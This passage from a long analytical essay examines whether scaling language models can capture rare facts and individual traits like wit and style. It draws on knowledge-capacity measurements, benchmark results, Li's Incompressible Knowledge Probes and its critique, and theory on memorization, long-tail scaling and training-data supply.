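The mathematical physicist Jonathan Gorard went further in an online thread in March 2026, arguing that the success of language models suggests that much of human culture has low Kolmogorov complexity. If so, a model wouldn't need to store enormous residuals, because much of what people took for residual is shared structure.

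A good predictor puts an upper bound on the complexity of the text it covers, but that bound includes the size of the model, which can be hundreds of gigabytes. The complexity can therefore be called low only relative to the vast amount of text. Fluency also doesn't show that the residual is small for any particular author. A model might write a passable column in almost any columnist's style and still assign a very low probability to the best line in a column that person actually wrote.

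Gorard makes an exception for the discovery of minimal representations, such as aphorisms. An aphorism puts into one sentence what would otherwise take a paragraph, and finding that sentence can take a long search. Since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, no procedure can always find the shortest version. But this limit applies to people as well as machines, and Oscar Wilde wrote good aphorisms without proving that they couldn't be shorter. Uncomputability therefore doesn't prevent models from learning to write aphorisms, though it may be hard for them to learn.

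### Supposed limits that fell

Supporters of scaling can also point to limits that models have since passed. Zador wrote in 2019 that neural networks couldn't approach a four-year-old's abilities in language, reasoning or common sense. Models now write fluent prose and solve problems in research mathematics.

Scores on two difficult tests have risen fast. The first is FrontierMath, maintained by the research organization Epoch AI, whose hardest tier originally had 50 research-level problems. Experts can take weeks to solve one, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which also gives GPT-5 Pro's score. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a later score, and QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, covers the launch and GPT-6 Astra's result. The second test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small game-like environments whose rules a player has to discover.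 Humans can solve all of them, and the ARC Prize Foundation publishes the scores of AI systems.

| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original problems | Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original problems | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original problems | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 43 corrected problems | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% |
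| ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at launch, March 2026 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |

GPT-6 Astra later solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Faulty problems may have caused some of the earlier shortfall, since Epoch's June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI had also funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original problems that Epoch used for scoring, but there is no sign that this helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the ones Epoch had held back. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

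These gains came partly from software around the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the same model scored 99.9% when it ran with context-management features designed by OpenAI, which added 37 points. The gains are good evidence against confident predictions of a hard limit, but weaker evidence that more parameters and data are enough.

This evidence is weaker still for wit or taste. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that computers can verify mathematical answers automatically, so a model can practise on a great many problems and learn from its successful attempts. A theorem learned for one problem also helps with many others. ARC-AGI-3's environments are new to the player but draw on ideas that recur across games, such as objects and goals. Success in both tests depends mainly on this shared structure.

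The choice of tests also affects which limits models appear to have overcome. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual reasoning benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that experts can do in several hours and whose output is easy to grade. It is much harder to grade whether a column sounds like its author. Researchers have tested models on wit, but they have mostly had to rely on people's opinions to grade the results.

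Problems can remain hard even when a computer can check the solutions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five systems on 68 open problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in a computer-checkable form. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems.

An older FrontierMath result is more relevant to residuals. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled many runs by different models for *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* and found 14 problems that only ChatGPT Agent had solved. Epoch suggests this was probably because ChatGPT Agent was the only system in the comparison that could search the web. None of the problems could be solved by simply looking up the answer, but finding particular published results seems to have supplied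 knowledge that the other models hadn't stored or couldn't use.

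## How many parameters incompressible knowledge needs

Without a search engine, a language model can draw only on the information stored in its parameters. Researchers can measure how much a model stores by training it on random facts. Because these facts have no shared structure, researchers know how many bits a full record of them would take, and can calculate from the model's predictions how many of those bits it must have stored. Dividing that number by the number of parameters gives the model's knowledge capacity.

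Allen-Zhu and Li (2024; Yuanzhi Li, not the Bojie Li who wrote *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*) measured how many parameters incompressible knowledge needs in *Physics of Language Models*, using biographies of imaginary people. For each person, a program picks a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random from fixed lists. Recording which of 300 universities was picked takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2, bits, and the five facts together take about 47 bits. The biography also names the city where the person works, but the employer determines that city, so it adds no bits.

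The researchers wrote the facts as English sentences with varied wording and trained models on sentences about as many as 20 million people. Well-trained models stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 20 million biographies, roughly a billion bits including the names, would fill half a billion parameters. With a little further training, the models could also answer questions about a person or compare two people's birthdays, which shows they could do more than recite the sentences.

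The figure barely moved when the researchers changed a model's depth or width, or rounded each parameter to 8 bits. It held even without the feed-forward layers, which other researchers have identified as where models store facts. Rounding to 4 bits, however, reduced it to 0.7.

Models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Starting each useful passage with a marker, similar to a web address, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. So 2 bits per parameter is close to a best case, and a rare fact on the open web probably takes more parameters to store than that rate would imply.

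Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, using uniformly random data and models of 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. They count any information a model holds about its training set, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that a model must extract from English sentences, which may explain part of the gap. They also trained models on growing amounts of data and found that a model memorizes until it is full, then holds less about particular examples and begins to generalize. In terms of the formula S + n × r, a model with spare capacity can store residuals, and the pressure to find shared structure rises when the data exceed that capacity.

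Some such limit must exist because a model with N parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bN) possible settings, so it can't record more than bN bits of random facts. At 8 bits per parameter, no improvement in training could raise Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter more than fourfold. The same limit applies to the earlier result in which a transformer's width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. If those facts are independent, the model must store the bits elsewhere in the model or in more precise parameters.

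Extra computation doesn't get around the limit either. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built models that run the same stack of layers several times before producing each token. With four passes, their models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. But in controlled experiments, looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter. The looped models were better at using stored facts, for example when a question required combining several. We would expect this if reasoning is mostly shared structure, which a model can apply repeatedly, while a random fact takes up space however long the model computes.

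### A test made of obscure facts

Those capacity measurements come from artificial data, mostly in small models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which Bojie Li first posted in April 2026 and later revised, uses real facts and much larger models. It grew out of Li and a few peers asking new models, over three years, about Hackergame, a hacking contest that a Chinese university's Linux club runs. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly answered that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

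Li's 1,400 questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. They cover facts such as the capital of Norway (tier 1), the year Hunan Normal University opened (tier 3), and the country that contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (tier 7; the answer is Canada). A language model generated most of the easy questions. It couldn't reliably generate hard ones, because its questions were limited to facts it had learned, so Li took the hard ones from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from publication records of computer scientists. To get full marks on a question about a scientist, a model has to give the right field and name something real, such as a paper or a co-author.

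Six reference models of increasing size determine the tiers. A question goes into the fourth tier, for example, if a model with 235 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 32 billion doesn't.

Li then compared accuracy with size for 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of size:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(N)

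where N is the number of parameters in billions. The fit has an R² of 0.910, which means that size alone accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy. The line gives these values:

| Parameters | Accuracy on the fitted line | Parameters added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24% | |
| 10 billion | 40% | 9 billion |
| 100 billion | 56% | 90 billion |
| 1 trillion | 72% | 900 billion |

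Scores grow log-linearly with parameter count. Each 16-point gain requires ten times the parameters, so each gain adds ten times as many parameters as the one before. A 10-point gain requires about 4.3 times the parameters, whatever the model's starting score.

A model ten times as large can hold about ten times as many facts, so storage itself grows roughly linearly with model size, not log-linearly. But the world has far more obscure facts than famous ones, and each tier of the test counts equally. A model therefore has to store many more facts to do well on each more obscure tier.

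The slope of the line depends heavily on how Li built the test, so it isn't an independent discovery about knowledge. By construction, the reference model with half a billion parameters can answer roughly the first tier, or one-seventh of the questions, and the one with a trillion can answer the first five tiers. This implies a rise of about 57 points over 3.3 tenfold increases in parameters, or 17 points per tenfold increase, close to the 15.9 that Li measured. How closely the other models fit the line is more informative, because they come from 19 companies and most weren't used to set the tiers.

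Earlier tests built in other ways also support log-linear growth. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal and colleagues, 2023) found that accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of model size. Li reports that this fit had an R² of 0.98 within BLOOM, a single family of models. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that the amount of training text a model would reproduce word for word grew log-linearly with its size.

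Two further results from Li's test fit the idea that it measures storage. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. Among these, the total number of parameters predicts accuracy better than the number used per token (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Allen-Zhu and Li had found a similar pattern in controlled experiments. Their model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet an ordinary model of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much. Li also compared 30 models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Thinking added 2.3 points on average and helped most in the middle tiers. It didn't help in the most obscure tier, presumably because reasoning can only help a model retrieve facts it has stored.

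### How far to trust it

Li is the chief scientist of Pine AI, a startup, and the only author of the preprint. The preprint's most widely shared claims were estimates of how many parameters closed models have, which their developers don't disclose. Li used the calibration in reverse to infer each model's size from its accuracy, and in the first version he estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters.

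Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found two problems with the original analysis, reran it, and got about 1.5 trillion parameters. The original analysis subtracted marks for wrong answers, but its code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot, and so inflated the size estimates for large ones. Sturb and LawrenceC also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else.

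Li replied that an AI agent and Claude Code had produced the paper, code, dataset and website in about four days, and that the work had gone online prematurely. The revised version no longer deducts marks and leaves out 89 faulty questions. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Estimates above a trillion are especially weak because the line was fitted to only two models of known size at that end.

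A score can also understate what a model has stored, because Li counts a refusal to answer as ignorance. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Scores depend on training data too, since a model that never saw a fact will miss it however large the model is. One reader of the check doubted that developers would find it worthwhile to train on the most obscure knowledge at all.

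These problems are serious for estimating the size of GPT-5.5, but they matter less for judging whether models of a given size have been getting better at storing facts.

### Newer models of the same size

If obscure facts are incompressible, better training methods shouldn't let a model of fixed size hold many more of them. Li tested this prediction against the Densing Law, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024.

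The law concerns capability density, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's test scores, divided by the number the model actually has. A model with 7 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 14 billion has a density of 2. Across 29 open models, Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Li uses a later figure of 3.5 months. At that rate, a new model could match one ten times its size from about a year earlier.

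If the law held for obscure facts, doubling a model's density would raise its score as much as doubling its size. Among the models in this test, the score rises by 14.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Spread over 3.5 months, that would be a gain of about 1.3 points a month, or 0.0129 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Li fitted accuracy to both size and release date for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.0013 a month, a tenth of what the law predicts. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0004 to 0.0033, so the trend is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

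This result has held up better than the size estimates. Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the test on the first version of the data. They adjusted for the company behind each model, left out the reference models and changed the scoring, and the trend stayed within 0.004 a month of zero every time. They add that Li's result shows a limit of the Densing Law rather than refuting it, because the law was never meant to cover recall of facts.

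Li ran the same analysis on scores that developers had published for other tests. MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro are broad sets of exam questions, GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and SimpleQA contains questions with short factual answers.

| Test | Open models | Monthly change at a fixed size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | +0.82 |
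| MMLU | 30 | +0.58 |
| Li's questions | 93 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | +0.03 |

Models of a given size have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Some of the difference may arise because developers have an incentive to train for the well-known tests, and the SimpleQA result is based on only ten models. Still, the gap is large, and it is consistent with the looped-model experiments, in which reasoning improved while storage stayed the same.

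Although Li's trend can't be distinguished from zero, the top of its interval is a rise in accuracy of 4 points a year, about as much as making a model 1.9 times as large would add. The data therefore allow for a real improvement in how many facts a model holds per parameter, but only one much slower than the Densing Law. If newer open models also refuse more often, as some closed ones do, the scores would understate any improvement.

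Extending the result from founding years to wit or taste is a much larger step. Li chose the questions so that almost nothing else a model has learned would help it infer the answers. Nobody has shown that a critic's verdicts or a columnist's turns of phrase are similarly hard to infer, and Li doesn't claim they are. When dividing up a model's parameters, Li groups register, the choice of language to suit an occasion, with grammar and vocabulary among the abilities that better training can compress. Style may also be compressible, or it may consist largely of details as arbitrary as dates. Applying the same fixed-size test to skills could help settle this.

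### A model of everyone

The capacity figures allow a rough estimate of how many parameters it would take to store people. In the worst case for scaling, everything about a person is residual. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that a person accumulates about 10^9 bits of long-term memory over a lifetime, or 125 megabytes. At 2 bits per parameter, storing that takes 5 × 10^8 parameters, which is a small model by current standards and about the size that would hold Allen-Zhu and Li's 20 million biographies.

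Eight billion people with nothing in common would need

8 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^8 = 4 × 10^18 parameters

which is 2.5 million times as many as the largest model in Li's calibration has. Using the figure of 3.6 bits from Morris and colleagues would bring it down to 2.2 × 10^18, which hardly helps.

People have a great deal in common. The essayist Gwern titled a 2010 essay *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, which, in the formula S + n × r, is a question about the size of r.

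Sharing language saves little, though it is the most obvious thing to share. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimate that a person stores about 1.5 megabytes in learning their language, or 12 million bits, which is just over 1% of Landauer's total. Sharing general knowledge probably saves much more. Millions of people remember the plot of *Titanic*, but a model needs to store it only once, plus a note of who has seen the film and what they thought of it. Private memories also overlap, such as those of guests at the same wedding.

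Nobody knows how much is left after all this sharing, but the table shows what different amounts would imply. It leaves out the shared part, which is negligible next to billions of residuals in every row except perhaps the last.

| Share of a person's memory that is residual | Bits per person | Parameters for eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10^9 | 4 × 10^18 |
| 1% | 10^7 | 4 × 10^16 |
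| 0.1% | 10^6 | 4 × 10^15 |
| 0.00004% | 400 | 1.6 × 10^12 |

Even if 99.9% of what each person remembers were shared, the model would need 2,500 times as many parameters as the largest in Li's sample. The largest model in the sample could hold only 400 bits per person, even if it stored nothing else. That is enough for the five random facts in about eight of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, or for 400 unpredictable yes-or-no answers.

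Four hundred such answers might be a fairly good guide to what makes someone laugh, but they wouldn't be nearly enough to reproduce what the person remembers. So the number of parameters needed depends on the model's purpose. A model that only has to amuse people, or write in their style, can leave out most of their memories. It can also leave out most people. Landauer's 10^9 bits include everything a person knows about friends, relatives and colleagues, so a model could match one human's knowledge of particular people with at most half a billion parameters, if the estimate is right and the model stores facts as efficiently as in the experiments. Only a model that has to store facts about everyone, which no human can do, needs an enormous number of parameters.

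Landauer's estimate may be too low, because it covers only what people remember, and a chef's palate or a comedian's timing might depend on more than that. Zador's figures for the brain's wiring give an upper estimate of 3.7 × 10^15 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a single person would take nearly 2 × 10^15 parameters, over a thousand times as many as the largest model in Li's sample. With estimates ranging from half a billion parameters to two quadrillion, the size of r for a skill is largely unknown.

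All these calculations also assume that the knowledge has to be stored in the parameters. If a model could instead look up a file on each person, eight billion files of 125 megabytes each would take up one exabyte, or about 50,000 large hard disks, which a company could buy. It would be harder to get the files written and to get a model to use a file as well as it uses what it learned in training.

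## Whether training data hold enough examples of each case

Extra parameters can't help a model with a case that is missing from its training data. Most cases in the long tail appear only a few times in any dataset, if at all, and some knowledge, such as why an editor cuts one paragraph and keeps another, may not appear anywhere.

### What to do with a single example

Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when data have a long tail, a learner often can't get close to the best achievable accuracy without memorizing the labels of examples it has seen only once. He counts a label as memorized if the learner gets it right when the example is in its training data but would probably get it wrong otherwise.

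Feldman treats each category in a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species, each in close-up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare. The learning algorithm isn't given the frequency of each one in advance, and it often can't label members of a subpopulation correctly until it has trained on at least one.

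In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Memorizing the label of that single example improves accuracy on later members if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all cases, but barely helps if the subpopulation is so rare that the learner will almost never see it again. The learner can't distinguish these situations from one example, so it has to memorize all the single examples to avoid missing the useful ones. In a long-tailed distribution, subpopulations with a frequency of around 1/n together account for too many cases to ignore.

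Feldman gives an example with 50,000 items, where the k-th most common appears 1/k as often as the first, as in the earlier example of a million instances. After 50,000 draws, about 17% of the examples are of items that have appeared only once, and those items will make up about 8% of future cases. If there are ten equally common labels, a learner that guesses will get nine in ten of those cases wrong, so failing to memorize those single examples lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points. Even the best possible learner is wrong about 15% of the time, because roughly 17% of future cases are of items it has never seen. A larger memory can recover the 7 points, but reducing the 15% takes more data or some way to infer one item's label from other items.

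Some training methods protect privacy by limiting how much a model can retain about any one example. Feldman cites a comparison in which such a method reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training. These methods also add noise to training, so difficulty with rare cases may not explain the whole gap.

Memorizing a label takes only a few bits, but some tasks require memorizing far more. Brown, Bun and colleagues proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020) that an accurate learner may have to store nearly everything about many of its lone examples, including details irrelevant to the task. In one of their tasks, each example is a string of yes-or-no features, and the learner must identify which subpopulation a new string came from. In each subpopulation, a few features are fixed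 and the rest are random.

Suppose examples have 1,000 binary features, ten of which are the same for every member of a subpopulation. After one example, any feature could be one of the ten, so the learner has to keep all 1,000 bits. Each further example rules out about half of the other features that have matched so far by chance, and after a dozen examples fewer than one of these remains on average. The learner then needs only about 110 bits, ten to locate each fixed feature and one to record its value.

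Scarce data can make the storage problem worse. If a critic praises a short, bleak novel translated from Hungarian, she may care about its length, its mood, its origin or none of these. That review alone doesn't give a model enough information to determine which details to keep. Fifty of her reviews probably would, and the model might then need to store fairly little.

Both proofs assume that learning about one subpopulation reveals little or nothing about another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language and images, though they expect weaker versions of their result to hold without it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, says it is unclear how far such theorems extend to more typical datasets. Whether the assumption holds for taste and wit is disputed. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization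 Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine rare features it has memorized. If so, a single example may help with more than its own subpopulation.

### How slowly a long tail yields

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, worked out how fast error falls for the simplest possible learner, a table. It stores every item it sees along with the label, and makes an error on any item it hasn't seen. If p_k is the probability of the k-th most common item, the expected error after D examples is

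error = Σ p_k × (1 − p_k)^D

Each term is the chance that the item comes up next, multiplied by the chance that it was missing from all D examples.

Suppose the frequencies follow a power law, with p_k proportional to k^−(1+α) for some positive α. Hutter showed that the error then falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, reach the same exponent for data and add one for parameters. They apply the idea to skills as well as facts, and assume that a model either has or lacks each one. The derivation takes three steps:

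1. If a model has learned the k most common instances, the ones it lacks have a total probability proportional to k^−α. That is its error.
2. If each instance takes up the same number of parameters, a model with N parameters can hold a number of instances proportional to N. Its error is therefore proportional to N^−α.
3. If a model needs to see an instance some fixed number of times to learn it, D examples are enough for the first k instances, where k is proportional to D^(1/(1+α)). Putting this into the first step gives an error proportional to D^(−α/(1+α)).

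With α = 0.25, the exponent is 0.25 for parameters and 0.2 for data. To halve the error, a model has to learn 16 times as many instances, which takes 16 times the parameters. The rarest of those instances is 16^1.25, or 32, times rarer than the rarest one the model had learned before, so the training data must be 32 times larger to include it often enough.

| Error, relative to the start | Parameters needed | Data needed |
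|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 16 times | 32 times |
| 1/4 | 256 times | 1,024 times |
| 1/10 | 10,000 times | 100,000 times |
| 1/100 | 100 million times | 10 billion times |

The error falls very slowly, but it has no floor, so some finite number of parameters and examples will reach any target above zero. Michaud and colleagues include a constant in their formula for loss, like the floor E in the scaling curve, but the long tail doesn't add to it. The long tail by itself can therefore create only a practical limit.

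Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks and α set to 0.4. The networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average error fell smoothly. In the Pythia family of language models, by contrast, the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that predicting a token usually draws on several pieces of knowledge. Average loss fell with an exponent of about 0.083. If that were the α of the theory, halving the error would take about 4,200 times the parameters and 8,500 times the data.

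Those figures shouldn't be taken too literally. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from first principles, but finds the same exponents only under certain conditions. It also suggests that networks learn many pieces gradually and in parallel.

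Pan and colleagues' work on grammar and facts fits the same pattern. Their exponent for facts equals Hutter's if d, their measure of how many facts are rare, is 1/(1+α). With α = 0.25, 32 times the data would halve the avoidable loss on facts and cut the loss on grammar to about 3% of its original value. A model could therefore learn to write grammatical sentences long before it learned many of the rarer facts.

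Pan and colleagues also trained models on facts that all appeared equally often. As model size increased, the loss barely changed at first, fell sharply past a certain size, and then levelled off again. Because the facts were equally common, training did not favour any fact over another, and the smaller models learned none of them fully. A plateau is therefore weak evidence that scaling has reached its limit, because performance can stay flat just below the size at which it jumps.

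According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations arise, and only secondarily on the learner. Slow progress on jokes might mean only that many kinds of joke are rare. But a learner that can infer new kinds of joke from familiar ones, unlike Hutter's table, may reduce its error much faster.

### How much text there is

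Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure leaves out low-quality text and allows for training on the same text several times. They expected developers to be using all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. The full paper, which Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) first posted two years earlier and later revised, gives these totals before any such adjustments:

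| Source | Estimated stock, in trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 |
| Pages that search engines index | 510 |
| The whole web, including pages they don't index | 3,100 |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 |

The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, so the usable stock was about 30 times as large. With α = 0.25, that is about enough to halve the error once. Developers have probably used some of that extra data since then. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

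More parameters can't make up for much missing data. Patel, who hosts the podcast on which Sutton appeared, asks how much data an infinitely large model would save. The Chinchilla study modeled loss as the sum of a constant, a term that shrinks as the number of parameters grows, and a term that shrinks as D^−0.28, where D is the amount of training data. When a model's size and data are chosen to minimize loss for the computation used in training, the parameter term is about 0.82 times as large as the data term. Infinitely many parameters would remove the parameter term, so the data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. The model would then need less data by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten.

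The total is also a poor guide to how many examples there are of any one case. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content. If the same share applied to tokens, the indexed web would hold under 7 trillion tokens of Chinese, less than the largest training sets of 2024.

Much of what individuals write, however, isn't public. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. That averages 36,000 to 100,000 tokens for each of roughly five billion internet users, though the amount varies enormously between people. Over a decade or two, the average user's text would rival the million tokens of the columnist in the earlier example. Private messages would be some of the best evidence of a person's humour, but Villalobos and colleagues think developers are unlikely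 to use them at scale, because of legal problems and because competing companies hold them.

### What nobody wrote down

In the 1960s, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. He called the knowledge they can't put into words tacit. For example, someone can pick a friend's face out of a thousand but can't explain how. A witness can help the police build a likeness by choosing from pictures of noses and mouths, which records some of this knowledge, but she still can't explain how she matches the pictures to her memory.

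The political scientist James Scott describes a physician in the early twentieth century who was remarkably good at diagnosing early syphilis but couldn't say how he did it. Two colleagues watched him for weeks before they worked out that he was responding to a slight tremor in his patients' eyes. Some writers conclude from cases like this that training data inherently lack the most valuable part of experts' knowledge, because experts never put it into words, and that no amount of scale can recover it from what they did write.

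The conclusion is right about information that left no trace, but tacit knowledge often leaves one. Computers now recognize faces very well because developers trained them on labelled photographs, and nobody had to explain how people do it. A learner can manage without an explanation if it has enough examples with the answers given. Films of the physician's patients, each labelled with his diagnosis, might have been enough for a learner to find the tremor.

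It is hard to estimate how much tacit knowledge is missing from training data. Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* examines 102 randomized trials of employment programmes for signs of such knowledge. Features such as duration and mentoring explained only about 30% of the variation in results, and the article suggests that practitioners' know-how accounts for part of the rest. But measurement error and unrecorded differences could also leave much of the variation unexplained. The article adds that AI can use tacit knowledge only after someone puts it into words, but face recognition is a counterexample.

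Reed (2026) makes a stronger case in *The Goodhart Singularity*. He distinguishes a description of a task from a record of someone doing it, and argues that for most economic tasks the internet holds advice and commentary but few records. He compares training on this material to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games, and adds that learning more from each example doesn't help when there are none. Programming is the main exception, because code is the work itself rather than a description of it.

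By this test, writing prose and writing jokes are also among the best-recorded human skills. Archives hold millions of finished columns, but far fewer abandoned drafts or explanations of why the writers abandoned them. So the gap in training data may be larger for an editor's judgement than for a writer's style, and larger still for a chef's palate.

Some of the missing information doesn't exist yet. Reed points out that nobody knows what a market wants until its customers respond, so a developer can't simulate their responses in advance. Similarly, comedians try out new jokes in small clubs because they don't know whether a joke works until they tell it.

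### Hundreds of experts for each skill

Where records are missing, developers pay people to make them. According to Patel, at least hundreds of experts work on each skill that a laboratory wants a model to learn. They write sample answers and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. He cites job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who draft realistic securities filings. The model also makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

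Reed describes similar piecemeal work at Mechanize, a company that builds environments for models to practise in. According to Reed, the company says one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one failure observed in a frontier model. This suggests that each skill is a separate case.

How much this matters depends on the number of instances. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year and each fix takes a week, a billion dollars would pay for roughly 170,000 fixes. That might be plenty for the common tasks of every occupation, but it would cover only a tiny fraction of eight billion people.

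Patel argues that a model's training can be very inefficient and still pay for itself, because the developer spreads the cost over billions of sessions. This works for formatting Word files, which millions of people need to do, but less well for learning one editor's taste, which may interest only her and her authors.

These accounts don't establish how many examples a model needs. Job listings show what developers buy, but developers may hire hundreds of experts to get variety or to have them check one another's work. Patel also argues that data must be driving progress because open models lag the best closed ones by only about four months, and companies can copy data more easily than training techniques. That is some evidence for the claim, but techniques also spread when researchers publish papers or change jobs.

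He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, from 50,000 to more than 500,000 times as many. An educated person also doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

People can learn an instance of a skill from few examples, which counts against the idea that each instance takes a great many bits. Suppose a new assistant learns what her editor likes from thirty manuscripts and the editor's comments on them. Everything she has learned about the editor was in those pages, so the residual r, given what she already knew, can't exceed the information they contain. If a model needs vastly more examples to learn the same thing, it either lacks shared structure that she has or learns less from each page, and both would be limits of the training recipe.

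### Adding data or changing the recipe

Recording more human activity provides more training data without changing the training method. Jacobs, in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*, reports that a company called SimpleClosure arranged nearly 100 sales of defunct startups' emails, documents, code and chat messages within a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 per startup. Such messages show colleagues disagreeing and changing their minds, which finished documents seldom do. They also contain the private words of employees who may never have agreed to the sale, and a privacy advocate quoted in the article doubts that removing names is enough to protect them.

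Robotics companies are doing the same with physical skills. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes one company that trained on more than a million hours of human video, and another that turned about 1,900 hours of first-person footage into over 18,000 hours of data that robots can use. Lorica stresses how elaborate this conversion is. Even good footage can leave out important information. A camera on a chef's head would show when she added salt, but not how the sauce tasted beforehand.

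Retrieval saves parameters and lets a model find a fact that appears on a single page in a collection of documents, so the model doesn't need to see each instance many times in training. The collection still has to grow with the number of instances. The forum post *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* compares two ways of sorting a list. Insertion sort can handle a list of any length, but it takes on the order of a trillion steps to sort a million items, whereas quicksort takes about 20 million. By analogy, the post argues that a system that memorizes needs more capacity as tasks become more varied, while one that learns as it goes can manage with a fixed amount. The post's argument rests on this analogy rather than on a measurement.

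A model that finds a columnist's old columns must also learn from them to write the next one. Language models can already learn to some extent from examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Training gives them a general ability to pick up a style from samples, which they can apply to one writer's work in the prompt. Several models accept prompts of a million tokens, which could hold the columnist's entire output.

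Learning from prompts partly supports each side. Ordinary training produces the ability, so supporters of scaling can fairly claim it as a product of scale. But the writer's residual never enters the parameters, so the model's success wouldn't show that a larger model had captured it. Someone must also supply the examples again with each new prompt. A developer can avoid that by training a copy of the model further on one author's work, but this requires a separate training run for each author.

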